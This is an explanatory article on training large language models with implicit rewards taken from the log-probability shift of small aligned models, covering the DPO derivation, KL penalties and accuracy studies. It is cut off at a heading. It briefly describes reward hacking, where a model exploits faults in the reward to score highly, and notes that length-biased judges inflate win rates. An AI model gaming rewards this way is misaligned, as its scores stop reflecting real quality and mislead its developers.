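# Training large language models on implicit rewards from small aligned models

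## Background: preference training and the cost of aligning large models

Training on implicit rewards from small aligned models is a way to improve a large language model by reusing the alignment of a much smaller one. Alignment here means any training after pretraining that changes which responses a model tends to give, whether towards responses that people like or towards correct answers. Researchers align a small model, which takes little compute, and compare the probabilities it assigns to a text before and after alignment. They then use the change as a reward for the large model, positive if the text became more likely and negative if it became less likely. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method of this kind, WSPO, for making chat models more helpful. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues,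 2026) applied the same idea to mathematical reasoning and called its method Direct-OPD.

### The probability of a response

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

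p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09. The product of several hundred such numbers is too small to handle conveniently, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41, the natural logarithm of 0.09. Each additional token adds a term that is zero or negative, so a long response usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, regardless of quality.

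A model's log-probability for a response is the sum of its log-probabilities for the response's tokens. If two models split text into the same tokens, the difference between their log-probabilities for a response is therefore also a sum with one term per token, and these terms show at which tokens the models differ.

### From demonstrations to preferences

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, so the model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B, with pretraining only, completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then produced unrelated fragments of internet text. Tülu 3 405B, which had full post-training, answered in two sentences.

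Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and the model learns to predict those responses token by token. This teaches the model the format of an answer, but not which of two plausible answers is better. To teach that, developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a person's choice between them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors for both kinds of work. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts, and the set of ranked responses had about 33,000. Human raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, an early sign of how much alignment can improve a small model.

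To turn choices into a number that training can maximize, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends on the difference in reward:

Pr(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that a response is preferred is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 73% when its reward is higher by 1, and 88% when its reward is higher by 2. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so preferences determine the rewards for each prompt only up to a constant.

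A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers often build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. They train it to minimize −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other. This raises the preferred response's reward relative to the other's.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The trouble is that the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as one reason for keeping the language model close to where it started. They also mention the danger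 that it collapses onto a few high-reward answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty. With P₀ for the starting model and P for the model in training, the aim is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(P ‖ P₀), where KL(P ‖ P₀) = E[log P(y|x) − log P₀(y|x)]

and E stands for the average over responses that P itself produces. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In words, one samples responses from the model in training, measures how much more log-probability it gives each of them than the starting model did, and averages. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric: KL(P ‖ P₀) and KL(P₀ ‖ P) generally differ. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. If it is too high, the model hardly changes. If it is too low, as Zhu and colleagues note, the result can be reward hacking, in which the model reaches high scores by exploiting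 faults in the reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. For each preference pair it minimizes

−log σ( β[log P(y_w|x) − log P₀(y_w|x)] − β[log P(y_l|x) − log P₀(y_l|x)] )

This is the loss of the reward model above, with the reward replaced by β times the change in the model's own log-probability. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. The substitution is exact under assumptions discussed in the next section, and it is the basis for computing a reward from two checkpoints of a model. DPO is much simpler to run than PPO, but it still needs preference pairs, and the training on them must be repeated for each large model.

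For mathematics and code, a program can often replace the human judge. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied this method to a pretrained model, adding a reward for correct formatting. The model sampled 16 responses to each question, and the algorithm compared each response's reward with the group average, so correct responses to hard questions were reinforced most strongly. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

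Some such recipes weaken or remove the KL penalty for drifting from the reference model. DeepSeek-AI used a very small coefficient, 0.001, and updated the reference model every 400 steps. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, left the penalty out, in line with other large-scale training reports. No one has shown that leaving it out harms accuracy, but doing so weakens the argument that the change in log-probabilities equals a reward, since that argument assumes the penalty is present.

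### Why large models are expensive to align

Lambert describes RLHF as needing more compute, data and time than supervised fine-tuning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes that verifiable rewards eliminate the need to collect human preferences and train a reward model. However, the full-size model must still generate responses throughout training. Each step of the DeepSeek run used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response, later raised to 65,536. Over 10,400 steps, the model generated about 5.3 million responses. Khatri and colleagues put the run at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

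Developers also have to repeat this work for every new model, and it takes longer for larger models because they generate responses more slowly. This is Feng and colleagues' main argument for running reinforcement learning on a small model and transferring the result. In their main comparison, four hours of transfer on 8 A100 GPUs (32 GPU-hours) brought a 1.7-billion-parameter model to roughly the accuracy that another project had reached with direct reinforcement learning on 32 such GPUs for at least a week (more than 5,000 GPU-hours). The four hours do not include the earlier run that produced the small aligned model, so the saving is largest when a suitable small model already exists or when several large models can share it.

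Even with an unlimited budget, a larger model may have no better supervisor than the smaller one had. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small models as stand-ins for humans who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. When they fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language-processing tasks, though results on predicting human preferences were considerably worse. WSPO and Direct-OPD address the same problem, but train the large model on what alignment changed in the small model instead of on the small model's labels.

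### The small pair and the log-probability shift

The small pair consists of a small model before alignment, p₀, and the same model after alignment, p₁. Both stay fixed while the large model trains. The large model has a starting checkpoint P₀ and a current version P. The log-probability shift is

Δ(x, y) = log p₁(y|x) − log p₀(y|x)

and an implicit reward is a reward read off from such a shift instead of coming from a separate reward model.

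The change in a small model's log-probabilities during alignment can rank answers differently from the aligned model's own probabilities. Suppose alignment raises the log-probability of a careful answer from −46 to −40 and lowers that of a glib answer from −28 to −30. The aligned small model still assigns the glib answer a far higher probability, so a large model that imitated it would mostly produce glib answers. A reward based on the change favours the careful answer, which scores +6, over the glib one, which scores −2. Subtracting the log-probabilities from before alignment removes the tendencies the small model already had, including those that come from its size.

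Training on the shift aims at a target distribution P* that reweights the large model's own starting probabilities:

P*(y|x) ∝ P₀(y|x) · exp(k Δ(x, y))

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side is rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses sum to 1. The factor k is the strength of the transfer. If the large model has only two possible responses, A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, and the shift is 0 for A and 1 for B, then the target gives B a probability of about 0.64 at k = 1 and about 0.83 at k = 2. Values of k above 1 push the large model further than alignment moved the small one, which is known as extrapolation. Zhu and colleagues write this factor as 1/γ and Feng and colleagues write it as 1/α, so a smaller γ or α means a stronger transfer.

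### How the experiments measure success

Four benchmarks recur in the literature on these methods:

- AlpacaEval 2, in the length-controlled form of Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimates how often GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, would prefer a model's responses to those of a GPT-4 Turbo baseline on 805 instructions if both had the same length.
- Arena-Hard, by Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, measures a win rate against a baseline model on 500 difficult prompts from real users, again with a language model as judge.
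- MT-Bench, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, uses a language model to grade conversations that start from 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to coding.
- AIME measures the share of competition mathematics problems for which a model gives the correct number.

Of the four benchmarks, only AIME has answers that a program can check outright. The other three depend on a judge with known biases. Dubois and colleagues found that instructing one GPT-4 model to answer in more detail raised its uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate from 50.0% to 64.3%; with the length correction, the rate reached 51.6%. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, but when they swapped the order of deliberately similar answers, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. A method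 that transfers mainly style could therefore do well on the judged benchmarks without improving AIME scores.

### Five assumptions

The method works only so far as five assumptions hold, and they can fail separately.

1. The shift Δ encodes a reward. This follows if p₁ is the best possible solution to a penalized objective that starts from p₀, whereas real training stops early and sometimes drops the penalty.
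2. The shift ranks responses well. A quantity can have the mathematical form of a reward and still put the worse of two responses first.
3. The shift carries over to another model. The small pair has to score text that a larger model wrote, possibly one from another family that splits text into different tokens.
4. The small model's alignment is more than shallow. If alignment changed only the first few tokens of a response, such as the opening of a refusal, Δ is close to zero everywhere else and the large model has little to learn from.
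5. The small model's limits do not bind the large one. For training on a weak model's labels there is reason to worry: *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds in which the main constraints are the weak model itself and the choice of training objective. Subtracting p₀ may remove some of the small model's faults, but it cannot supply a judgement that the small model never acquired.

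## How a log-probability shift encodes a reward

The idea that the shift Δ encodes a reward comes from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective. With the models from before and after training, one can use this solution to work back to the reward. Rafailov and colleagues derive this solution by treating each complete response to a prompt as one option in a very long list. They ignore the limits of real networks and assume the trained model can be any distribution over that list.

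### Deriving the reward from the two models

The small model starts as p₀. For a prompt x, training looks for the distribution p that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log p(y|x) − log p₀(y|x)]

where both averages are over responses sampled from p. Dividing by −β turns this into the problem of minimizing

E[log p(y|x) − log p₀(y|x) − r(x, y)/β]

The two terms after log p(y|x) are minus the logarithm of p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). These products would form a probability distribution if they summed to 1. The next step is therefore to divide each of them by their total over all possible responses:

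Z(x) = Σ p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

p*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Written in terms of p*, the quantity to minimize is

KL(p ‖ p*) − log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the starting model, the reward and β, but not on p, so training can improve the objective only by reducing the divergence, and the unique optimum is p*. Under p*, each response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with p₀ as the prior and the exponential factor as the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that Bayesian inference is the better way to understand the procedure.

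Now suppose that alignment reached the optimum, so that p₁ = p*. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · [log p₁(y|x) − log p₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x) = β · Δ(x, y) + β · log Z(x)

DPO uses this identity to train a model from preferences. Weak-to-strong methods use it in reverse, to recover the reward from two already trained checkpoints.

### What the shift leaves undetermined

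The term β · log Z(x) can't be computed in practice because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The term is the same for all responses to a prompt, though, so it cancels in any comparison between two of them. It also doesn't affect training, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies every product p₀ · exp(r/β) by the same factor, and dividing by Z(x) removes that factor.

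Shifts cannot be compared across prompts, so a response with a shift of 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response with a shift of 1 on another. A shift of zero doesn't indicate neutral quality either. Because probabilities sum to 1, alignment cannot make every response more likely, and a decent response can have a negative shift if the alternatives were better. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one equals β · Δ, the one for which Z(x) = 1. Their proof requires p₀ to give every response a probability above zero.

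The reward's scale also can't be recovered from Δ. A reward difference of 1 under β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 10 under β = 1 both give a difference of 10 in Δ. As Feng and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from the two checkpoints which of these happened, so nobody can calibrate the strength of the transfer in advance for every combination of models.

### Putting the reward on the large model

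The same derivation applies to the large model, with β · Δ as the reward, P₀ as the starting point and a new penalty coefficient λ. The optimum is

P*(y|x) ∝ P₀(y|x) · exp(k Δ(x, y)) = P₀(y|x) · [p₁(y|x)/p₀(y|x)]^k, with k = β/λ

At k = 1, the large model has the same penalty coefficient as the small model had, and at k = 2 it has half that coefficient. If the large model is identical to the small model before alignment, k = 1 gives back p₁.

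Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) had already proposed this target at k = 1 in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, but they sampled from it directly instead of training a model towards it. They illustrate it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small aligned model answers with a city, as the user wants, but hasn't learned the right one. The large pretrained model has learned the facts but might answer with a year. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the small pair's ratio favours cities over years, while the large model still determines which city.

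A prompt with three possible responses is enough to show the arithmetic.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before alignment, p₀ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Small model after alignment, p₁ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Ratio p₁/p₀ | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Shift Δ | −0.51 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Large model at the start, P₀ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Target P* at k = 1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Target P* at k = 2 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

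For k = 1, one multiplies P₀ by the ratios to get 0.12, 0.5 and 0.6, then divides by their sum, 1.22. For k = 2, one squares the ratios first, and the sum is 1.77. If β was 1, rewards of 0, 0.51 and 1.20 would have produced this small pair. B would then have a positive reward despite its shift of zero.

The target at k = 1 lowers the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.10, whereas imitating the small aligned model would raise it to 0.3. B loses probability even though its shift is zero, because C gains. As k grows, the large model's own probabilities matter less. At k = 10, the strength that Zhu and colleagues used in most of their experiments, C would have a probability of 99.8%.

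The sum 1.22 also reveals a gap in the WSPO derivation. The large model's log-probability shift at the exact target is kΔ minus the logarithm of this sum, but the WSPO loss fits the shift to kΔ alone. Zhu and colleagues justify this in their appendix by saying that the sum will be close to 1 as long as the trained model is a valid distribution, but the sum depends only on P₀, p₀, p₁ and k, which all stay fixed, so training can't bring it closer to 1. In the example, a perfect fit at k = 1 would need probabilities that add up to 1.22. The loss therefore leads to P* only approximately, and the result depends on which responses are in the training set. Feng and colleagues maximize the penalized objective itself, at least in its idealized form, and its optimum is automatically normalized.

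### Splitting the shift into tokens

The shift has one term for each token:

Δ(x, y) = Σₜ δₜ, where δₜ = log p₁(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the small model gave the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 before alignment, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 after it. The log-ratios for the tokens are 0.18, 0.69 and 0. They add up to 0.88, which is the log-ratio for the whole response, log(0.216/0.09). Most of the change is at the second token. This decomposition is exact and needs no assumption about how the models were trained. Methods that work on single tokens, such as *TLRS-DPO* (2026), start from it.

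It is tempting to read δₜ as the reward for token t, but that isn't quite right. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as a separate decision and show that, at the optimum,

β · δₜ = (reward for token t) + V(after token t) − V(before token t)

The value V of an unfinished response is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(future reward/β) over continuations sampled from p₀. Suppose β = 1 and a mathematics problem has a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If p₀ solves the problem 20% of the time, the value at the start is 0.30. If an early token raises the chance of success to 60%, the value rises to 0.71, and the token's term is 0.41, although no reward has arrived yet. The remaining terms add up to 0.29 if the answer is correct and −0.71 if it is wrong. When all the terms in the response are added, the intermediate values cancel,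 leaving the final reward minus the starting value. This is the sequence-level formula with log Z(x) = 0.30.

This is useful because the token terms credit a good step when it happens instead of only at the end. But the values reflect how the small model would probably continue. A step that keeps a 1.5-billion-parameter model from failing may make no difference to a larger one. This mismatch doesn't matter if training uses the whole sum Δ, but it can matter when each token gets credit only for its own term, as in Direct-OPD.

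*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) shows that DPO learns the best estimate of a token-level reward if the reward for a response is a linear combination of token rewards. In practice, according to the paper, how well the token terms measure each token's contribution depends on the DPO data.

Δ splits exactly into per-token terms, but the target P* doesn't split into per-token targets. Under P*, the probability of a first token depends on its own ratio and on the ratios of everything the large model might write after it. Mitchell and colleagues reweight and normalize one token at a time, which they describe as an approximation because the exact sum over responses is intractable.

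### Any fine-tuned model has an implicit reward

The derivation started from a reward and arrived at p₁. One can also take any two models whatsoever, define a reward as β · Δ, and ask which model is optimal for it. Substituting it into the formula for the optimum gives

p₀(y|x) · exp(Δ(x, y)) = p₀(y|x) · p₁(y|x)/p₀(y|x) = p₁(y|x)

so the answer is always p₁. Zhu and colleagues prove in this way that any fine-tuned model solves some KL-penalized problem, and Mitchell and colleagues rely on the same fact to apply their method to any fine-tuned model.

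The result holds by construction, so it would also hold for a small model trained on wrong answers, whose implicit reward would be highest for wrong answers. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) point out that every language model is optimal for some reward, and add that this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". The two models need not be related. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning beyond Teacher* that the log-ratio can be computed between models of different sizes, neither of which came from the other by reinforcement learning, and they still regard it as a meaningful training signal.

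The identity guarantees that a reward exists, but not that it is the one the trainers intended. For that, p₁ has to be close to the optimum for the intended reward, which depends on the particular training run and can't be proved algebraically. Zhu and colleagues do not make this distinction when they say that a reward model trained on preference data can be written as the change between two checkpoints. Feng and colleagues are more careful and write of treating the aligned model as the optimum for some latent reward. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) says only that the log-ratio is "expected to be" a reward that reflects the preferences of the task.

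One can make the difference explicit by adding a term e(x, y) for everything that training changed apart from the intended reward:

Δ(x, y) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x) + e(x, y)

In the example with three responses, C may have doubled in probability because it was correct, because it was longer, or because it opened with a polite phrase common in the training data. The shift Δ is 0.69 in each case. The target multiplies Δ by k, so extrapolation amplifies e along with r.

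Length is a particular concern because the shift is a sum over tokens. If alignment raised the log-probability of a typical token in some writing style by only 0.01, a 600-token answer in that style would gain 6 and a 100-token answer would gain 1, regardless of content. The shift can also encode a length preference that the trainers intended. In one test, Zhu and colleagues trained a small model with PPO on a reward of 0 for summaries of 20 to 30 tokens and −1 for all others, then used its shift to train a larger model.

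The choice of p₀ determines which training stages e reflects. Shifts add up across stages, so the shift from a pretrained model to a preference-trained one is the sum of the shifts from supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The large model therefore learns from both stages if p₀ is the pretrained model, but only from preference training if p₀ is the fine-tuned model. Zhu and colleagues used the pretrained model as p₀ in the summary test, where they thought the large model needed no further knowledge. For dialogue they used the fine-tuned model, to keep out the base models' biases.

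### Small models aligned by plain fine-tuning

Many small aligned models never went through reinforcement learning or DPO. Two of the three model families in Mitchell and colleagues' experiments used chat models made by supervised fine-tuning alone, among them Vicuna, which learned from conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared.

Supervised fine-tuning usually has no KL penalty. With unlimited data and training, p₁ would become the distribution q of the people or models that wrote the demonstrations, and the shift would be

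Δ(x, y) = log q(y|x) − log p₀(y|x)

This reward favours answers that are more typical of the demonstrators than of the pretrained model. It favours good answers to the extent that the demonstrators gave them, and it favours the demonstrators' habits and mistakes just as much. An excellent answer in a style they never used gets a low reward. The training run also had no β, so the reward's scale is a convention.

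*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning learns a reward implicit in the demonstrations, just as DPO learns one from preferences. The paper shows that matching a model's behaviour to an expert's while staying near the pretrained model is equivalent to finding a reward and the best model for it. Measuring the mismatch by total variation, a distance between probability distributions, yields the ordinary fine-tuning loss. This is a reason to think that a fine-tuned model's log-probability shift encodes a reward, although the reward is still one for resembling the demonstrators.

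The same derivation shows that the part of the loss that refers to the pretrained model is constant during optimization, so it doesn't penalize the model for moving away from the pretrained model. The size of the shift therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps as well as on the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues found that compensating with a lower learning rate improved the model after a later round of DPO, in the best case raising its win rate from 15.6% to 21.5%.

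### Training that stops short of the optimum

Real training also ends before it reaches the optimum. How much this matters depends on whether the model was moving evenly towards it. Suppose training in the example had stopped when every log-ratio had reached half its final value, apart from normalization. The small model would then be at about (0.40, 0.31, 0.29). The order of the responses by Δ would be unchanged and the differences would be half as large, so this pair at k = 2 would give the same target as the fully trained pair at k = 1. Incomplete training of this kind has the same effect as a larger β, and a higher k corrects it.

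But the small model may also learn some things before others. If training had first moved probability from A to B and stopped at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the shifts would be −0.22, 0.29 and 0. B would then rank above C, and no positive value of k could change that order. Extrapolation would push the large model further towards the wrong response.

Some evidence suggests that the changes are uneven. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of token-level rewards during a DPO run. The ranking of tokens by reward size grew closer to that of the final checkpoint as training went on, but the top fifth at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the last. In a separate run, the paper examined the token weights that its own method learned. The top fifth early in training shared 33.6% of its tokens with the top fifth at the end, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Which tokens matter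 most can therefore depend on when training stops. These comparisons use the last checkpoint as the standard, though it may itself be far from the optimum.

Some reasoning recipes drop the KL penalty, which causes a different problem. As β approaches zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. The shift would then separate those responses from the rest but would not rank the rest. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, any distribution over correct answers is optimal without the penalty, so the reward no longer determines a single p₁. In practice, training stops well before reaching an optimum, and Δ depends on the path the optimizer took. A positive shift may still be a good sign that a response is correct, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

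*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that the penalty can keep a model from reaching the optimal policy, meaning the one that earns the most task reward. Recovering the reward from two checkpoints depends instead on reaching the optimum of the penalized objective, and a model can be at that optimum while scoring well below the best possible reward. The small model that is best at solving problems is therefore not necessarily the one whose shift gives the most faithful reward.

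## How accurately implicit rewards rank responses

To test how well the shift Δ ranks responses, researchers use preference pairs that the model did not see in training. A reward's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score, and guessing yields 50%. An implicit reward ranks a pair correctly when Δ is larger for the preferred response, so the unknown constants β and log Z(x) don't affect its accuracy.

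### Ranking by the shift and ranking by probability

One early result is weaker evidence against implicit rewards than it appears. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference-trained models assign a higher probability to the response people prefer. Most of the models did so for fewer than 60% of pairs. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, four open 7-billion-parameter chat models did so for 40% to 42% of pairs, or 53% to 54% after correcting for length.

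These figures concern log p₁, not Δ. As in the earlier example of the careful and the glib answer, the two can disagree, even after perfect training. If a share a of raters prefers y_w to y_l, then at the optimum

Δ(x, y_w) − Δ(x, y_l) = (1/β) · log[a/(1 − a)]

With a = 75% and β = 0.1, the difference is 11, which is too small to overturn the rejected response's initial lead of 20 in log-probability. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the starting model's ranking of two responses, so Δ may rank responses accurately even when log p₁ does not.

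They also calculated the accuracy that perfect optimization would have reached on the same data. For the four chat models, the median over a range of β was 93% to 99%. Part of the gap between these figures and the measured accuracy may exist because the models never trained on these preferences. The rest suggests that real training moves log-probabilities much less than the theory assumes. A uniform shortfall would not change the ranking by Δ, but measuring log p₁ can't show whether the shortfall is uniform.

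### Implicit and explicit rewards on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured the accuracy of Δ itself. Using three base models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and three preference datasets, they trained models with DPO and explicit reward models on the same preferences. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments. On other datasets it was more accurate over 90% of the time, by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. In a typical case, Gemma-2B trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, both rewards were 70.8% accurate on held-out dialogues, but on other datasets the implicit reward averaged 59.7% and the explicit one 64.1%.

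The implicit reward also helped less than the explicit reward in training. Lin and colleagues had Gemma-2B write eight responses to each prompt, used a reward to pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval started at 10.1%. Two rounds with the explicit reward raised it to 13.9%, and two rounds with the implicit reward raised it to 11.1%.

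This left open why the two kinds of reward differ, since both start from the same language model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them more closely in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They built one reward of each kind from each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit reward came from an added layer applied to the network's internal representation of the whole response, and the implicit reward was β · Δ. All parameters were trainable in both cases. Both kinds fitted the training data with accuracy above 99%, so any difference on new data comes from how they generalize.

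For chat, they trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose preferences were labelled by GPT-4. To change the wording of the test responses without changing the meaning, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase them or translate them into French or Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found one that had altered the meaning. For mathematics, they trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. They also tested both on parts of RewardBench, a collection of test sets for reward models. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the six models and three training runs each.

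| Training data | Test data | Kind of shift | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | none | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, paraphrased | wording | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, in French | wording | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | the same, in Spanish | wording | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | domain | 51.3 | 73.7 |
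| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | domain | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | domain | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | none | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | domain | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | domain | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust than explicit rewards to changes in wording. In the mathematics experiment, the implicit reward's accuracy fell from 97.2% to the level of guessing, while the explicit reward's stayed near 99%. The test pairs came from a separate benchmark, though, so they may differ from the training pairs in more than wording. The chat results support the conclusion less clearly. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of reward by about the same amount, 6.5 and 6.7 points, and translation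 lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more. The difference between them is that the implicit reward was already almost 11 points less accurate on ordinary held-out responses. Razin and colleagues attribute this gap to wording too, because held-out responses resemble the training responses in kind but use different words.

The implicit reward was often more accurate than the explicit one under a change of domain, but not always. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 71.7% on the reasoning part of RewardBench and the explicit one scored 83.0%. When they trained on Chatbot Arena data instead, the implicit reward scored higher, at 73.6% against 62.0%. Their UltraFeedback runs used roughly 100,000 pairs and the later study used 2,000, which may explain some of the disagreement.

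### Why wording matters so much

The explanation that Razin and colleagues propose starts from a single training step. Suppose the step teaches a model to prefer y⁺ to y⁻. An explicit reward for some new response then changes in proportion to

⟨h_new, h⁺ − h⁻⟩

where each h is the vector with which the network represents a prompt and response, and the brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a paraphrase of the preferred response gains reward too. (The derivation holds the vectors themselves fixed.)

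For an implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. A token that appears in both the new response and y⁺ raises the new response's reward if the contexts are similar. If the new response instead has a different token that would fit in the same place, its reward can fall, because the two tokens compete for probability. Training the model to prefer one response can therefore lower the reward of another that means the same thing.

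Suppose a model gives one-token responses, answering "yes" or "no" with probability 0.3 each and "certainly" or "nope" with probability 0.2 each. Training on "yes" over "no" changes the scores of those two tokens only. If it doubles the weight of "yes" and halves that of "no", the four weights are 0.6, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum gives "certainly" and "nope" a probability of 0.17 each. Both have the same negative shift, so Δ does not rank either above the other. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, with one-token responses and fixed representations, an implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on tokens that were not in the training data, however long training lasts. An explicit reward can do better if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

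The result was even starker in an experiment with slightly longer responses. The researchers trained models to prefer agreement with a statement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", to disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward ranked these phrases perfectly. On new pairs such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time, which means it almost always preferred disagreement. The choice of phrases probably contributed, since the new agreeing responses open with "My", a word that had opened only disagreeing responses in training. But a reward that is misled by the opening word has the weakness at issue, because it follows the tokens instead of the meaning.

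Razin and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap between implicit and explicit rewards. A popular one was that an implicit reward has the harder job because the same model must learn to produce good responses as well as recognize them. To test this, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point once. Such cycles are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward identified the valid cycle in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, although the model couldn't generate a single valid cycle. Averaging the explicit reward over all the tokens' representations didn't remove the gap, and neither did leaving log p₀ out of the implicit reward. The Hamiltonian result is encouraging for weak-to-strong transfer because it means that a small pair can in principle judge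 solutions that the small model couldn't write.

### Credit for single tokens

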